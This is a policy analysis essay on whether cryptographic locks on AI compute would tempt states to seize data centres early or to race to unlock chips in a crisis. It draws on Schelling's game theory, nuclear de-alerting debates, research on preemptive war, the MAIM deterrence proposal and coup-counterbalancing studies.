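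Nuclear weapons may also make waiting less frightening. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even a country with a massive lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear power that lost control of its compute would still have its deterrent, so it might settle for a moderate payment. But Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically possible. A government that wrongly expected AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons would have the same reason to act early as one that expected this correctly.

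Bargains are likely to fail when their benefits would not go to the person who decides on the seizure. Powell describes a country whose ruling faction prefers a costly war to a good settlement because victory would help it stay in office. Its domestic rivals would gain enough from peace to compensate it, but they cannot credibly promise to do so once they are in power. A leader who needs unlocked compute to hold on to power at home is in much the same position. Even if the other keyholders offered the country generous terms, the leader might still seize the data centres because a successor would enjoy the benefits of the deal.

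## The case that locked compute makes crises more dangerous

An approaching lock gives a state a reason to seize compute early. That reason ends when the lock takes effect, but a later crisis between governments could create a different one. If two states both have chips behind the lock, each may start to break it during the crisis for fear that the other has already begun. This preemption could happen even if both governments would much rather keep the lock.

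Crisis stability means that neither side gains by moving first in an acute confrontation. The evidence on whether locked compute would be stable in this sense comes from Cold War theory and from a long dispute over whether to make nuclear missiles slower to launch.

### Two states that would both rather wait

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason themselves into war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he realises that the burglar may think so.

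Two states with locked compute could be in a similar position. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, each state decides during a crisis whether to leave its chips locked or break the lock. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | The other stays locked | The other unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay locked | 3 | −5 |
| Unlock | 2 | −1 |

Each state prefers mutual restraint to unlocking alone, so neither wants to break the agreement if the other will keep it. The worst outcome for either state is to have its compute locked while the other runs whatever it likes.

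If the other state unlocks with probability *p*, staying locked is worth 3 − 8*p* and unlocking is worth 2 − 3*p*, so a state does better to stay locked only if it thinks *p* is below 0.2. A state that was 75% sure its rival would stay locked would still unlock. If both states reasoned this way, each would get −1 rather than the 3 from both staying locked.

Schelling's general rule for such thresholds is to divide the loss from wrongly attacking by the loss from wrongly holding back. Here, a state that unlocks when its rival would have stayed locked gets 2 instead of 3, so it loses 1. A state that stays locked when its rival unlocks gets −5 instead of −1, so it loses 4. A state should therefore hold back only while the odds that its rival will unlock are below one to four, a probability of 20%.

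Now suppose each state has a reserve of compute that it can use without anyone's approval, so that being caught locked is worth −2 instead of −5. Either mistake then lowers a state's payoff by 1, and the threshold rises to 50%. Each state can be much more suspicious of the other before it acts, even though the reserve doesn't make them trust each other more. Schelling makes the related point that worry about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles, because a state needs enough left after a first strike to retaliate.

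### Why fear need not spiral

Schelling found that fear in such a crisis does not feed on itself between players who calculate, even if each side worries about what the other thinks it is thinking. In his model, each side had a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a motive that the model had missed, and both sides knew these chances. If either chance was large enough to make one side attack in self-defence, both sides attacked. Otherwise, both held back and only the original risk remained.

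In the compute example, if each state has a 15% chance of unlocking its compute by mistake, both choose to keep it locked. If the chance rises to 21%, both are certain to unlock. Even if only one state is that unreliable, the other will unlock to protect itself, and the first will expect this and unlock too. A crisis could therefore look calm until shortly before both states unlocked, and their past restraint would not show how close they were to the threshold.

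A state also has more reason to unlock early if it expects a long crisis. In Schelling's version with alternating turns, the result is still all or nothing, but the risks from all the remaining turns accumulate. If each state sees a 2% chance per day that the other will unlock by mistake, the cumulative risk passes 20% on the twelfth day. A state that expected the confrontation to last that long would do better to unlock at the start.

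Schelling's model also supports an argument for locks. He compares rivals who fear surprise attack to distrustful business partners who each keep their own padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can do business only if both have one. Each side gains by visibly giving up its ability to surprise the other.

A lock on compute would work like these padlocks if neither state could unlock without the other noticing and catching up. Staying locked while the other state unlocked would then be worth about −1, the same as if both had unlocked, so no suspicion short of certainty would justify unlocking. This reasoning would fail if one state could escape the lock in secret.

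### False alarms

Fear spirals if it makes people more likely to act without deciding to. A frightened householder's finger tightens on the trigger, which frightens the burglar, whose finger tightens too. Schelling describes a similar spiral driven by deliberate choices about warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. As it grows more worried, it demands less evidence before retaliating, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

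Schelling shows that two sides with identical systems and equal chances of attacking deliberately would be better off with no warning systems. But they would struggle to enforce an agreement to go without them, because neither could see how much evidence the other would demand before acting in a future emergency.

Governments watching each other's data centres would have the same problem. An unexplained rise in electricity use might prompt a telephone call in quiet times but look like proof that unlocking had begun in a crisis. The conclusion that both sides would be better off without warning systems applies less well to locked compute. A false alarm starts a war in Schelling's model, but here it might start weeks of technical work that a government could still halt. Without monitoring, a rival could also unlock its compute undetected.

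### A state and its keyholders

The same fear could arise between a state and the keyholders who license its chips. The keyholders may worry that the state is about to seize the data centres, and the state may worry that the keyholders are about to stop its chips. Unlike the two states in the earlier example, the state and the keyholders face very different consequences if they are wrong.

Suppose the keyholders lose 2 if they stop the chips of a state that would not have seized the data centres, since they can restore the licences and apologise. They lose 8 if they fail to stop the chips before a seizure. Under Schelling's rule, they should stop the chips once they think a seizure is more than 20% likely. The state loses 6, through sanctions and lost trade, if it seizes the data centres when the keyholders would have gone on signing licences. It loses 4 if it waits until they have cut it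 off. The state should therefore seize the data centres only if it thinks a cut-off is more than 60% likely.

The state is much slower to act than the keyholders, but this doesn't protect either side. If the state learns that the keyholders put the chance of a seizure at 25%, it can work out that they will stop its chips. It should then seize the data centres, even though it had not intended to before. In a crisis, keyholders are readier to use an off-switch that they can easily reverse, because a mistake does less damage. The state knows this, so a reversible switch may not be safer than a permanent one.

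A state that seized the data centres early would gain the time left on the current licences, and its technicians could start trying to break the lock sooner. This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed, disabled or taken away. Fear of a cut-off would probably peak just before a licence renewal, although seized chips would be most useful to the state just after one.

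The keyholders are also a group, so the spiral that Schelling could not find between two calculating players reappears. He notes that if a group's members have different thresholds for attacking and decide by vote, the chance that a majority votes to attack rises gradually as they perceive more danger. The other side sees this and becomes more dangerous itself.

How fast the chance of a stop rises depends on the voting rule. Suppose three of five keyholders must sign, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least three refuse and the chips stop is about 6%. If each keyholder's chance of refusing doubles to 40%, it rises to about 32%. If all five must sign, even a 20% chance of refusal each gives a 67% chance that somebody refuses, enough to push the state in the example past its 60% threshold. In practice, keyholders would watch one another and probably refuse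 together, which would make a stop harder to predict from their individual attitudes.

Keyholders might also withhold signatures to extract a concession, even when they do not expect a seizure. Schelling distinguishes threats that deter an action from threats that compel one, and observes that a compelling threat often means punishing the other side until it gives in. Suspending licences would work this way, because the state would lose computing time every day until it complied.

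The state could respond by openly starting to break the lock, hoping to frighten the keyholders into signing again. Schelling calls this kind of behaviour brinkmanship. He describes the brink of war as a curved slope on which both sides may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which someone must choose to jump. In one of his examples, each week that the other side refuses to comply carries a 1% risk of disaster. Over half a year, the total risk reaches about 23%, although neither side has decided to cause the disaster.

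### Rearmament in a world without nuclear weapons

Half a century after his paper on surprise attack, Schelling (2009) applied similar reasoning to nuclear abolition in *A world without nuclear weapons?* He points out that governments would still know how to build the bomb. He thinks the useful question about a disarmed country is how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but he suggests India might need a few weeks or less. The plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so he expects responsible governments to keep some available and to assume that others have too.

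If a major war seemed likely, each government would expect the others to rearm and would hurry to do so first. The winner of that race might bomb its enemies' weapons facilities, or threaten to bomb them unless inspectors were allowed in to dismantle the facilities. Schelling concludes that ten or more countries would keep plans for rebuilding their weapons ready for immediate use, with drills and lists of targets, and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He prefers the existing standoff, in which the large nuclear powers have had decades to protect their weapons against surprise attack.

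Governments in a world of locked compute might make similar plans. They would want to know how many chips each rival could unlock and by what date. They might train teams to unlock their own chips and draw up plans to disable everyone else's. If they expected a rival with unlocked chips to gain a decisive advantage, a dispute unrelated to AI could set off a race to unlock chips.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replies that Schelling overrates what a few nuclear weapons can do. Following the writer Ward Wilson, Bollfrass argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy lost only when its armies were surrounded. Powers that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted this reasoning, so they would be less eager to rebuild their weapons and less alarmed if a rival did. They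 would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. Bollfrass also argues that the United States and Russia would never have disarmed without first settling their relations, so they would have less reason to panic.

Doubts fairly similar to Bollfrass's about small arsenals apply to compute. If a state needed many months of unrestricted computing to gain a decisive advantage, a week's head start would be worth little, and states would have little reason to race. Aarne and Petrie's doubts about an advantage gained within hours support the same conclusion.

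The point about better relations does not apply well to locked compute. Nuclear abolition would probably require trust between the great powers, but one attraction of a hardware lock is that rivals could accept it without that trust. States with locked chips might therefore enter a crisis as hostile to each other as before.

O'Hanlon (2012) is sceptical of nuclear abolition but not opposed to it. He wants any treaty to contain clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. Schelling raises the possibility that all sides could quickly agree to build small deterrent forces, using the inspections already in place for disarmament. A treaty on compute could similarly let every party unlock a fixed share of its chips once inspectors had confirmed a violation. A state that followed the procedure would look less like an aggressor. But the parties would have to agree quickly that a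 violation had occurred, which would be hard if the accused state was one of the keyholders.

### The dispute over slowing nuclear launches

De-alerting means making nuclear weapons physically slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. The debate over de-alerting is the closest real parallel to the one over delay safeguards. Supporters of de-alerting want to prevent accidental, unauthorized or hasty launches. A group that included James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, estimated that a president who believed missiles were on their way would have at most 12 minutes to choose a response.

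Opponents of de-alerting fear that states would race to restore their weapons in a crisis. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue that each government would worry about being slower than its rival, and so would streamline and rehearse the restoration, perhaps cutting corners on safety. Once the race began, neither side would know whether the other would stop short of war.

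Bailey and Barish also warn that warheads stored together in a few places would be tempting targets, since a handful of weapons might cripple the American ability to retaliate. During a crisis, governments would see inspectors verifying that warheads stayed in storage as enemy agents and restrict their access. The United States might hesitate to restore its weapons for fear of provoking an attack, which would make a first strike more attractive to a less cautious opponent.

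The Obama administration accepted a version of this argument in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) recounts that the review considered keeping fewer land-based missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea. The review concluded that either step could make a crisis less stable, because an enemy might strike before the United States had finished restoring its weapons to alert. In 1998, the British government rejected storing its submarines' warheads ashore for a similar reason. It feared that, with the warheads ashore, a worsening situation could force ministers to decide earlier and more hastily.

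Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man". They point out that the United States and Russia already plan to ready many more weapons in a crisis. The United States would send extra submarines to sea, rearm its bombers and disperse them to other bases, and Russia could easily mistake this for preparation to strike. They argue that if a race to readiness is destabilising, it is just as destabilising today.

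This reply shows that de-alerting would not create the danger, but the race could still become worse, because the side that fell behind would have much more to lose than it does now. By their own estimates, either country could respond to a surprise attack today with roughly 900 warheads, because its alert missiles could launch before the attack arrived. If all weapons were off alert, about 88 American and 37 Russian warheads would survive in missile silos.

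Their other reply is stronger, because it holds even if such a race begins. A first strike makes sense only if it can prevent devastating retaliation, which would take only a few surviving weapons. Using US Defense Department software, Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that 37 Russian warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. They also imagine two countries with only ten missiles each, all off alert, where an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60% (0.95^10), which leaves a roughly 40% chance that at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities.

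On this view, states can safely make weapons slower to launch if an enemy can't destroy them during the delay. In its 1998 review, for example, Britain refused to store warheads ashore but lengthened the notice for firing from a patrolling submarine from minutes to days. An enemy would struggle to find the submarine in that time, but would know where to look for a warhead store.

History also offers some support. In 1989, Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships during rising tension could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he ordered them removed from all surface ships. NATO relaxed the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie report that none of these steps proved destabilising.

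However, the states that took these steps kept other weapons on alert, and they mostly slowed weapons that they no longer considered essential. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Karas (2001) explains that a state need not care much how long a weapon takes to restore if it can do without that weapon. For weapons that states still relied on, Karas looked for measures that both sides could verify and afford, that would leave forces no more vulnerable, and that would let both sides restore their weapons equally quickly. No measure convincingly met all these criteria.

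Karas also notes that a false warning is most likely to start a nuclear war during an international crisis, when governments might already have put their de-alerted weapons back on alert. Similarly, a lock on compute might prevent reckless use in quiet years, but frightened governments could break it in a crisis, when the delay is most needed.

### What carries over to compute

The best argument for de-alerting nuclear weapons is much weaker when applied to compute, because chips are not a retaliatory force. Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that after a surprise attack on de-alerted forces, the United States would have about 3% of its strategic warheads left and Russia about 1.5%. That is enough to deter an attack because each warhead can destroy a city. A state left with 3% of its compute would need about 33 days to do what used to take one day, and could not credibly threaten much with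 it. A compute reserve would have to be a far larger share of the total to be as reassuring, which would also give a leader more compute for a power grab.

On the other hand, losing access to compute does less immediate harm than a nuclear attack. A state that still trusted its nuclear deterrent could safely wait longer than one that relied on AI for its defence.

Locking compute would also give attackers more ways to disable it. Schelling objected in 2009 that storing warheads away from missiles lets an enemy disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. Similarly, an enemy could disable locked chips by attacking the data centre, the keyholders' signing equipment or the link that carries the licences. A state might therefore break the lock to guard against outside sabotage, even if it trusted every keyholder.

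Missiles on alert can launch within minutes, and Kristensen and McKinzie expect that returning weapons to alert would take days to weeks if their warheads were in central storage. Unlocking compute might take weeks, and a state would then need more time to use the chips. Suppose two states would each take 60 days to unlock their chips and 30 more to gain a decisive advantage. If one started and the other noticed and followed three days later, the first would be only three days ahead. The second would therefore have time to wait for evidence before responding. But if it took more than 30 days to notice, the first state would have its advantage before the second had finished unlocking.

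Unequal unlocking speeds make waiting more dangerous. If one state needs 20 days to unlock and the other still needs 60, and both start together, the faster state gains its advantage on day 50, ten days before its rival has any unlocked chips. The slower state would have to start more than ten days before the faster one to unlock in time, so it might begin at the first sign of trouble. The faster state could easily take this for aggression. Karas's requirement that both sides be able to restore their weapons equally quickly would matter just as much for compute but would be hard to meet, because states differ in technical skill.

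A slow process can still be dangerous. An extract from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), describes how European armies mobilised in 1914. Railways and army reserves formed a slow, cumbersome mechanism that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. A government two weeks into unlocking its chips might feel similarly trapped, because a pause would put it behind any rival that secretly carried on. The delay would give diplomats time to arrange a joint halt, but each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

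Nuclear strategists never fully resolved how visible crisis preparations should be. According to Schelling, they wanted urgent preparations to be either unnoticeable, so they would not alarm the enemy, or so visible that the enemy would be reassured when it saw none. For compute, only the second option seems workable, because a government that could not detect an unlocking would have to allow for one in every crisis, even when its rival had done nothing.

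## The case that states seldom act on an incentive to move first

The arguments about early seizure and crisis instability both depend on the assumption that a government with a good reason to move first will usually do so. History gives some reason to doubt this, since governments have often feared surprise attack but have rarely gone to war to forestall one.

### Three preemptive wars in a century

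The best-known evidence comes from *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), in which the political scientist Dan Reiter studied wars between states since 1816 and found that preemptive wars almost never happen. The myth in the title is the idea that any small incident can start a war between two armed and frightened states.

Reiter classifies these wars by the attacker's motive. In a passage quoted in an essay on E-International Relations, he describes preemption as "motivated by fear, not by greed". An attack by a state that sees a chance to take territory is therefore not preemptive. According to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, Reiter counts only three preemptive wars in the past century: World War I, China's intervention in the Korean War, and the 1967 Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

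The Six-Day War may not belong even on this short list. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) challenges the common view that it was preemptive. The historian Roland Popp, whose work the same E-International Relations essay discusses, argues that Israeli leaders saw Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran as an opportunity to change the status quo. Decades later, historians still disagree about that motive. Outsiders would find it at least as hard to judge why a government had seized its data centres, especially as a government acting from ambition would also claim to be acting from fear.

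Reiter thinks political consequences restrain leaders. A government that strikes first can look like the aggressor and may lose allies and support at home. It also gives up any chance that the other side was bluffing or would have backed down.

Preemptive wars should also be rare for a more general reason. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that such a war requires the advantage of striking first to outweigh the losses from fighting, which it seldom does. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and each would suffer losses worth 15 from the fighting. Each can expect 35 from war (50 − 15), so any division that gives each more than 35 is better for both than fighting.

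If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, each state can expect 45 from attacking first and will reject any bargain that gives it less. Bargains that satisfy both states still exist, including an even split, and disappear only when the advantage of striking first exceeds 15 points, because each side would then demand more than half. The first-strike advantage therefore has to exceed the average cost of fighting, which is 15 in this example, to rule out a bargain, and wars between states are usually very costly.

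### What a count of wars leaves out

Preventive wars seem to be much more common than preemptive ones. The Carnegie Council observes that most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively. This standard is generous, because it relies on the attackers' own reasons and almost any aggressor can describe a future threat. Still, Reiter's count covers only wars driven by fear of an imminent attack, so it cannot show that governments ignore long-term decline. It is more relevant to a crisis race to unlock chips than to a seizure years before a lock is in place.

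A first-strike advantage can also contribute to wars that don't look preemptive. In the example above, a 10-point advantage shrinks the range of acceptable bargains from 30 points to 10, which leaves the two states less room for error. If one of them overestimates its strength by 12 points, it will reject an even split that it would have accepted without the first-strike advantage. A historian would probably blame the resulting war on misjudgement.

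The broader evidence on such advantages is mixed. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in an influential article that wars become more likely when technology and geography make attacking easier and more effective. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) compared this idea with three and a half centuries of European and world history and found only partial support.

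Wars can also be rare when the incentives to start them are strong, because governments can see danger coming and make concessions to avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 20 of 100 crises each side would gain by striking first. In 18 of the 20, one side notices the danger and makes a concession, and the other two end in war. A count of wars would show preemption in only 2% of crises, even though the incentive was strong in 20% and both of the dangerous crises that the parties failed to settle led to war.

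A government that feared losing control of the chips on its soil could refuse to join a compute-lock treaty instead of seizing the chips, and the treaty might fail as a result. Early seizure is more likely when someone else can impose the lock, such as a foreign supplier that will sell only locked chips, or when a faction inside the government wants the compute before its leaders agree to give up control of it. Where states can refuse, a low number of seizures would be weak evidence that the lock had worked, because the states that most needed restraining might never have accepted it.

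### A deterrent that depends on acting early

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy for advanced AI on the expectation that states would act early. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. They might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and his coauthors think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

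The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival has to act before it has suffered any harm, based on what it thinks an unfinished AI project will become. If states seldom act on such beliefs, they are unlikely to attack each other's data centres, but the threat meant to deter a bid for dominance also loses much of its force.

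Critics doubt that rivals would recognise the moment to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that no distinct threshold separates superintelligence from earlier systems. A rival might see a series of slightly better systems, none of which clearly justified the risk of war. If it waited for an unmistakable sign, it might be too late to act.

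Observing a rival's project is less of an obstacle, at least for China. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI development closely, and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent this. But IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might have good information about an American project and still see no reason to sabotage it.

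Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis similarly suggest that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. In a reply on AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, or military cyber units to prepare attacks on its data centres, because this is already their job. They add that a state that let AI systems improve themselves would alarm even its allies, because the result might be uncontrollable.

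This reply is convincing about preparation, because a government can have the means of sabotage ready without foreseeing exactly how it will use them. But a cyber unit with access to a data centre still needs permission to shut it down, and the political leaders who give that permission have to consider retaliation. Reiter's evidence concerns this later decision. However, covert sabotage requires fewer resources than open war and is easier to deny, so a count of wars probably understates how often states would use it.

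Researchers at RAND have questioned whether deterrence of this kind is wise. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates MAIM and its implications for policy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls the idea compelling but does not want limits on AI to depend on great powers threatening each other with force. He would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances between rivals, and more resilient societies.

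Formal models do not settle the question. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that two rivals sabotage each other when they play the game only once, and that preemptive strikes make the situation even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. A one-shot game leaves out much of what might restrain a real government, such as having to deal with angry allies or a vengeful rival afterward.

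A lock on compute could make the threat of a response more credible. Under MAIM, rivals must judge when ordinary AI development has turned into a bid for dominance. Breaking a shared lock is a much clearer sign of such a bid, especially if troops have just entered the data centres. The remaining delay also gives leaders time to confirm what happened. Neither the signal nor the delay helps if a state defeats the lock in secret.

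### When leaders might attack over AI

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect states to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much more doubtful that states would go to war over such projects. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine whether the arrival of AGI could tempt states to use force, either to keep its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

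Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the published version:

- the expected shift in power, including how large and how fast it will be
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger

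The last variable reflects the commitment problem. All four depend on what leaders believe, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

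If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the leading state may be at least as dangerous as one that is falling behind, the focus of most worries about first moves. The leader would also lose the most from a lock on its compute and would probably have the most chips within its borders. Keyholders who focused on reassuring the laggards could easily overlook the leader.

An attack is more likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is even more likely if they expect these changes to come quickly and think the first state to gain an advantage will keep it for a long time. Clark sums this up by asking whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind can expect to catch up, so they have less reason to attack.

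According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on war if they believed three things: that a rival's AI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war that would destroy them anyway. If a leader had a 30% chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all three would be under 3%. But a leader who is convinced that AI will decide everything may also be more likely to believe that an attack would work and stay limited, and the chance of holding all three could then be several times higher.

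The low estimate therefore depends partly on leaders remaining unconvinced, and their beliefs could change much faster than the military balance. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what advanced AI will be like may make preventive pressures especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of ambiguity before advanced AI arrives, because governments are more likely to miscalculate during it.

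Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no rival could stop a country's AI development by destroying a few sites. This would make a preventive strike less attractive, but it could also make a lock less effective. If the keyholders' last resort against a seizure was to disable the data centres by force, hardened sites would take them longer to disable, so the lock would have to hold for longer.

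### Games about racing and a strategy for surviving

Since no state has yet faced this decision, researchers have asked people to act it out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required officials to bypass the government's usual processes.

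This result supports one part of the case for a lock, because a lock that visibly gives advisers more time could make them less aggressive. But the participants were giving advice in an exercise, with neither war nor their political survival at stake. The result also suggests that a government could become more aggressive if it believed a rival had found a way around the lock, because it would suddenly think it had very little time.

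RAND has since developed a game, Breakwater, to study preventive action more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces its design. The game is designed to examine when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the timing of AI development affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time.

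RAND presents its findings from Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A few early games can suggest how a crisis might unfold, but they cannot show how often real governments would attack. Breakwater also concerns attacks on a competitor, so even many games would provide little evidence about whether a government would seize its own data centres.

Two days before the Breakwater paper, RAND published a strategy for making such attacks less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

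The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where a country that could "ride out" an attack did not have to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller recalls that in the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, their weapons were much more likely to survive one, and crises became less intense. David Frelinger adds that leaders could then risk waiting, because a mistaken decision was less likely to be fatal.

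This history complicates the sceptics' case. The superpowers avoided a preemptive nuclear war partly because they spent years and a great deal of money reducing the advantage of striking first. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if they had left their weapons exposed. A state whose compute depended on other governments' signatures, with no reserve and no way to catch up if another state cheated, would be closer to the superpowers' position in the 1950s.

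Frelinger and Mueller also doubt that governments have much control over AI progress. They compare the race to shooting unmapped rapids, where a crew has to keep the boat upright in a current it cannot stop. A compute lock assumes that governments can control at least the chips. If they cannot, resilience would still be useful, but a lock covering only part of the world's compute might create false confidence.

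### Seizing chips at home

Most of this evidence concerns attacks on other countries. A government deciding whether to seize data centres on its own soil would weigh the decision differently, as the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework show.

| | Attacking a rival's AI programme | Seizing compute at home |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | A rival may pull ahead at an uncertain date | The state loses some control of its chips, on a date it may know years in advance |
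| Chance of success | The rival may rebuild or have hidden sites | The state gets the chips, though it may still have to break a lock |
| Cost | Retaliation, possibly nuclear war | Sanctions, lost trade and no new chips |
| Expected conflict | The stronger rival may make harsh demands | The keyholders may use licences to make harsh demands |

The largest difference is how much each side would lose by fighting. In the bargaining example above, two states that would each lose 15 points in a war had plenty of reason to settle, even with a 10-point advantage from moving first. If the state and the keyholders would each lose only 4 points in a fight over the chips, the same advantage rules out any bargain, because each side could expect 56 from acting first (50 + 10 − 4) and they have only 100 to divide.

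The other keyholders could use sanctions to make seizure less attractive again. If credible sanctions raised the state's losses from 4 to 20 points, it could expect only 40 from moving first. The keyholders would still want 56, leaving four points of room for a bargain. Sanctions that also hurt the keyholders would leave more room, if the state believed the keyholders would impose them.

Political deterrents may also be weaker when a government seizes data centres within its own borders. Unlike a government that bombs another country's data centres, which is plainly the attacker, it can claim that it is protecting national property from foreign control, and much of its public might agree. Other states may condemn the seizure as a breach of the agreement, but they are less likely to treat it as an act of war. For these reasons, the record of coups is probably a closer guide to whether a government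 would seize data centres at home than the record of wars between states.

The restraint that makes early seizure less likely could also slow the keyholders' response to one. Responding might require sanctions, sabotage or force against a government that has not yet attacked anyone. If leaders usually hold back in such situations, keyholders could take much longer to respond to a seizure than to detect it, and a leader considering a seizure who knew the historical record might count on that delay.

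## Evidence on whether people act early when they expect a barrier

Real leaders may not calculate like the one in the announced-lock example, but people have faced barriers that partly resemble a lock. Army officers have watched their rulers build rival forces, investors have held money in funds that could suspend withdrawals, and Japan's government lost its oil imports in 1941. Laboratory games and a French nuclear test during a military revolt give evidence about a related pressure, the fear that someone else will strike or seize something first.

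### Coups against rulers who build a rival force

Rulers who distrust their army often create armed forces outside its command, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Like a compute lock, counterbalancing leaves a power grab possible but makes quick, unopposed success less likely. A new militia takes time to recruit, arm and train, so officers considering a coup may expect their chances to be worse if they wait.

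De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing with data on state security forces and sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist the coup. But coup attempts were no rarer under these rulers, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

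This is evidence against the claim that a lock would deter seizure, because plotters who faced a rival force tried about as often despite worse odds. If leaders reacted to a lock in the same way, attempted seizures would fail more often but would not become less frequent. A lock could still be very valuable. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. If a rival force cut the success rate from 50% to a hypothetical 30%, attempts would have to become two-thirds more frequent for successful coups to be as common as before.

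The rise in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force is harder to interpret. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that De Bruin could not rule out that the rulers who create new forces already face a high risk of a coup. The same bias could hide a deterrent effect, because if the most threatened rulers counterbalance most, an average number of attempts against them might mean that the rival forces deterred some plotters. A lock would be just as hard to evaluate, since states would presumably push hardest for one when they most feared a power grab.

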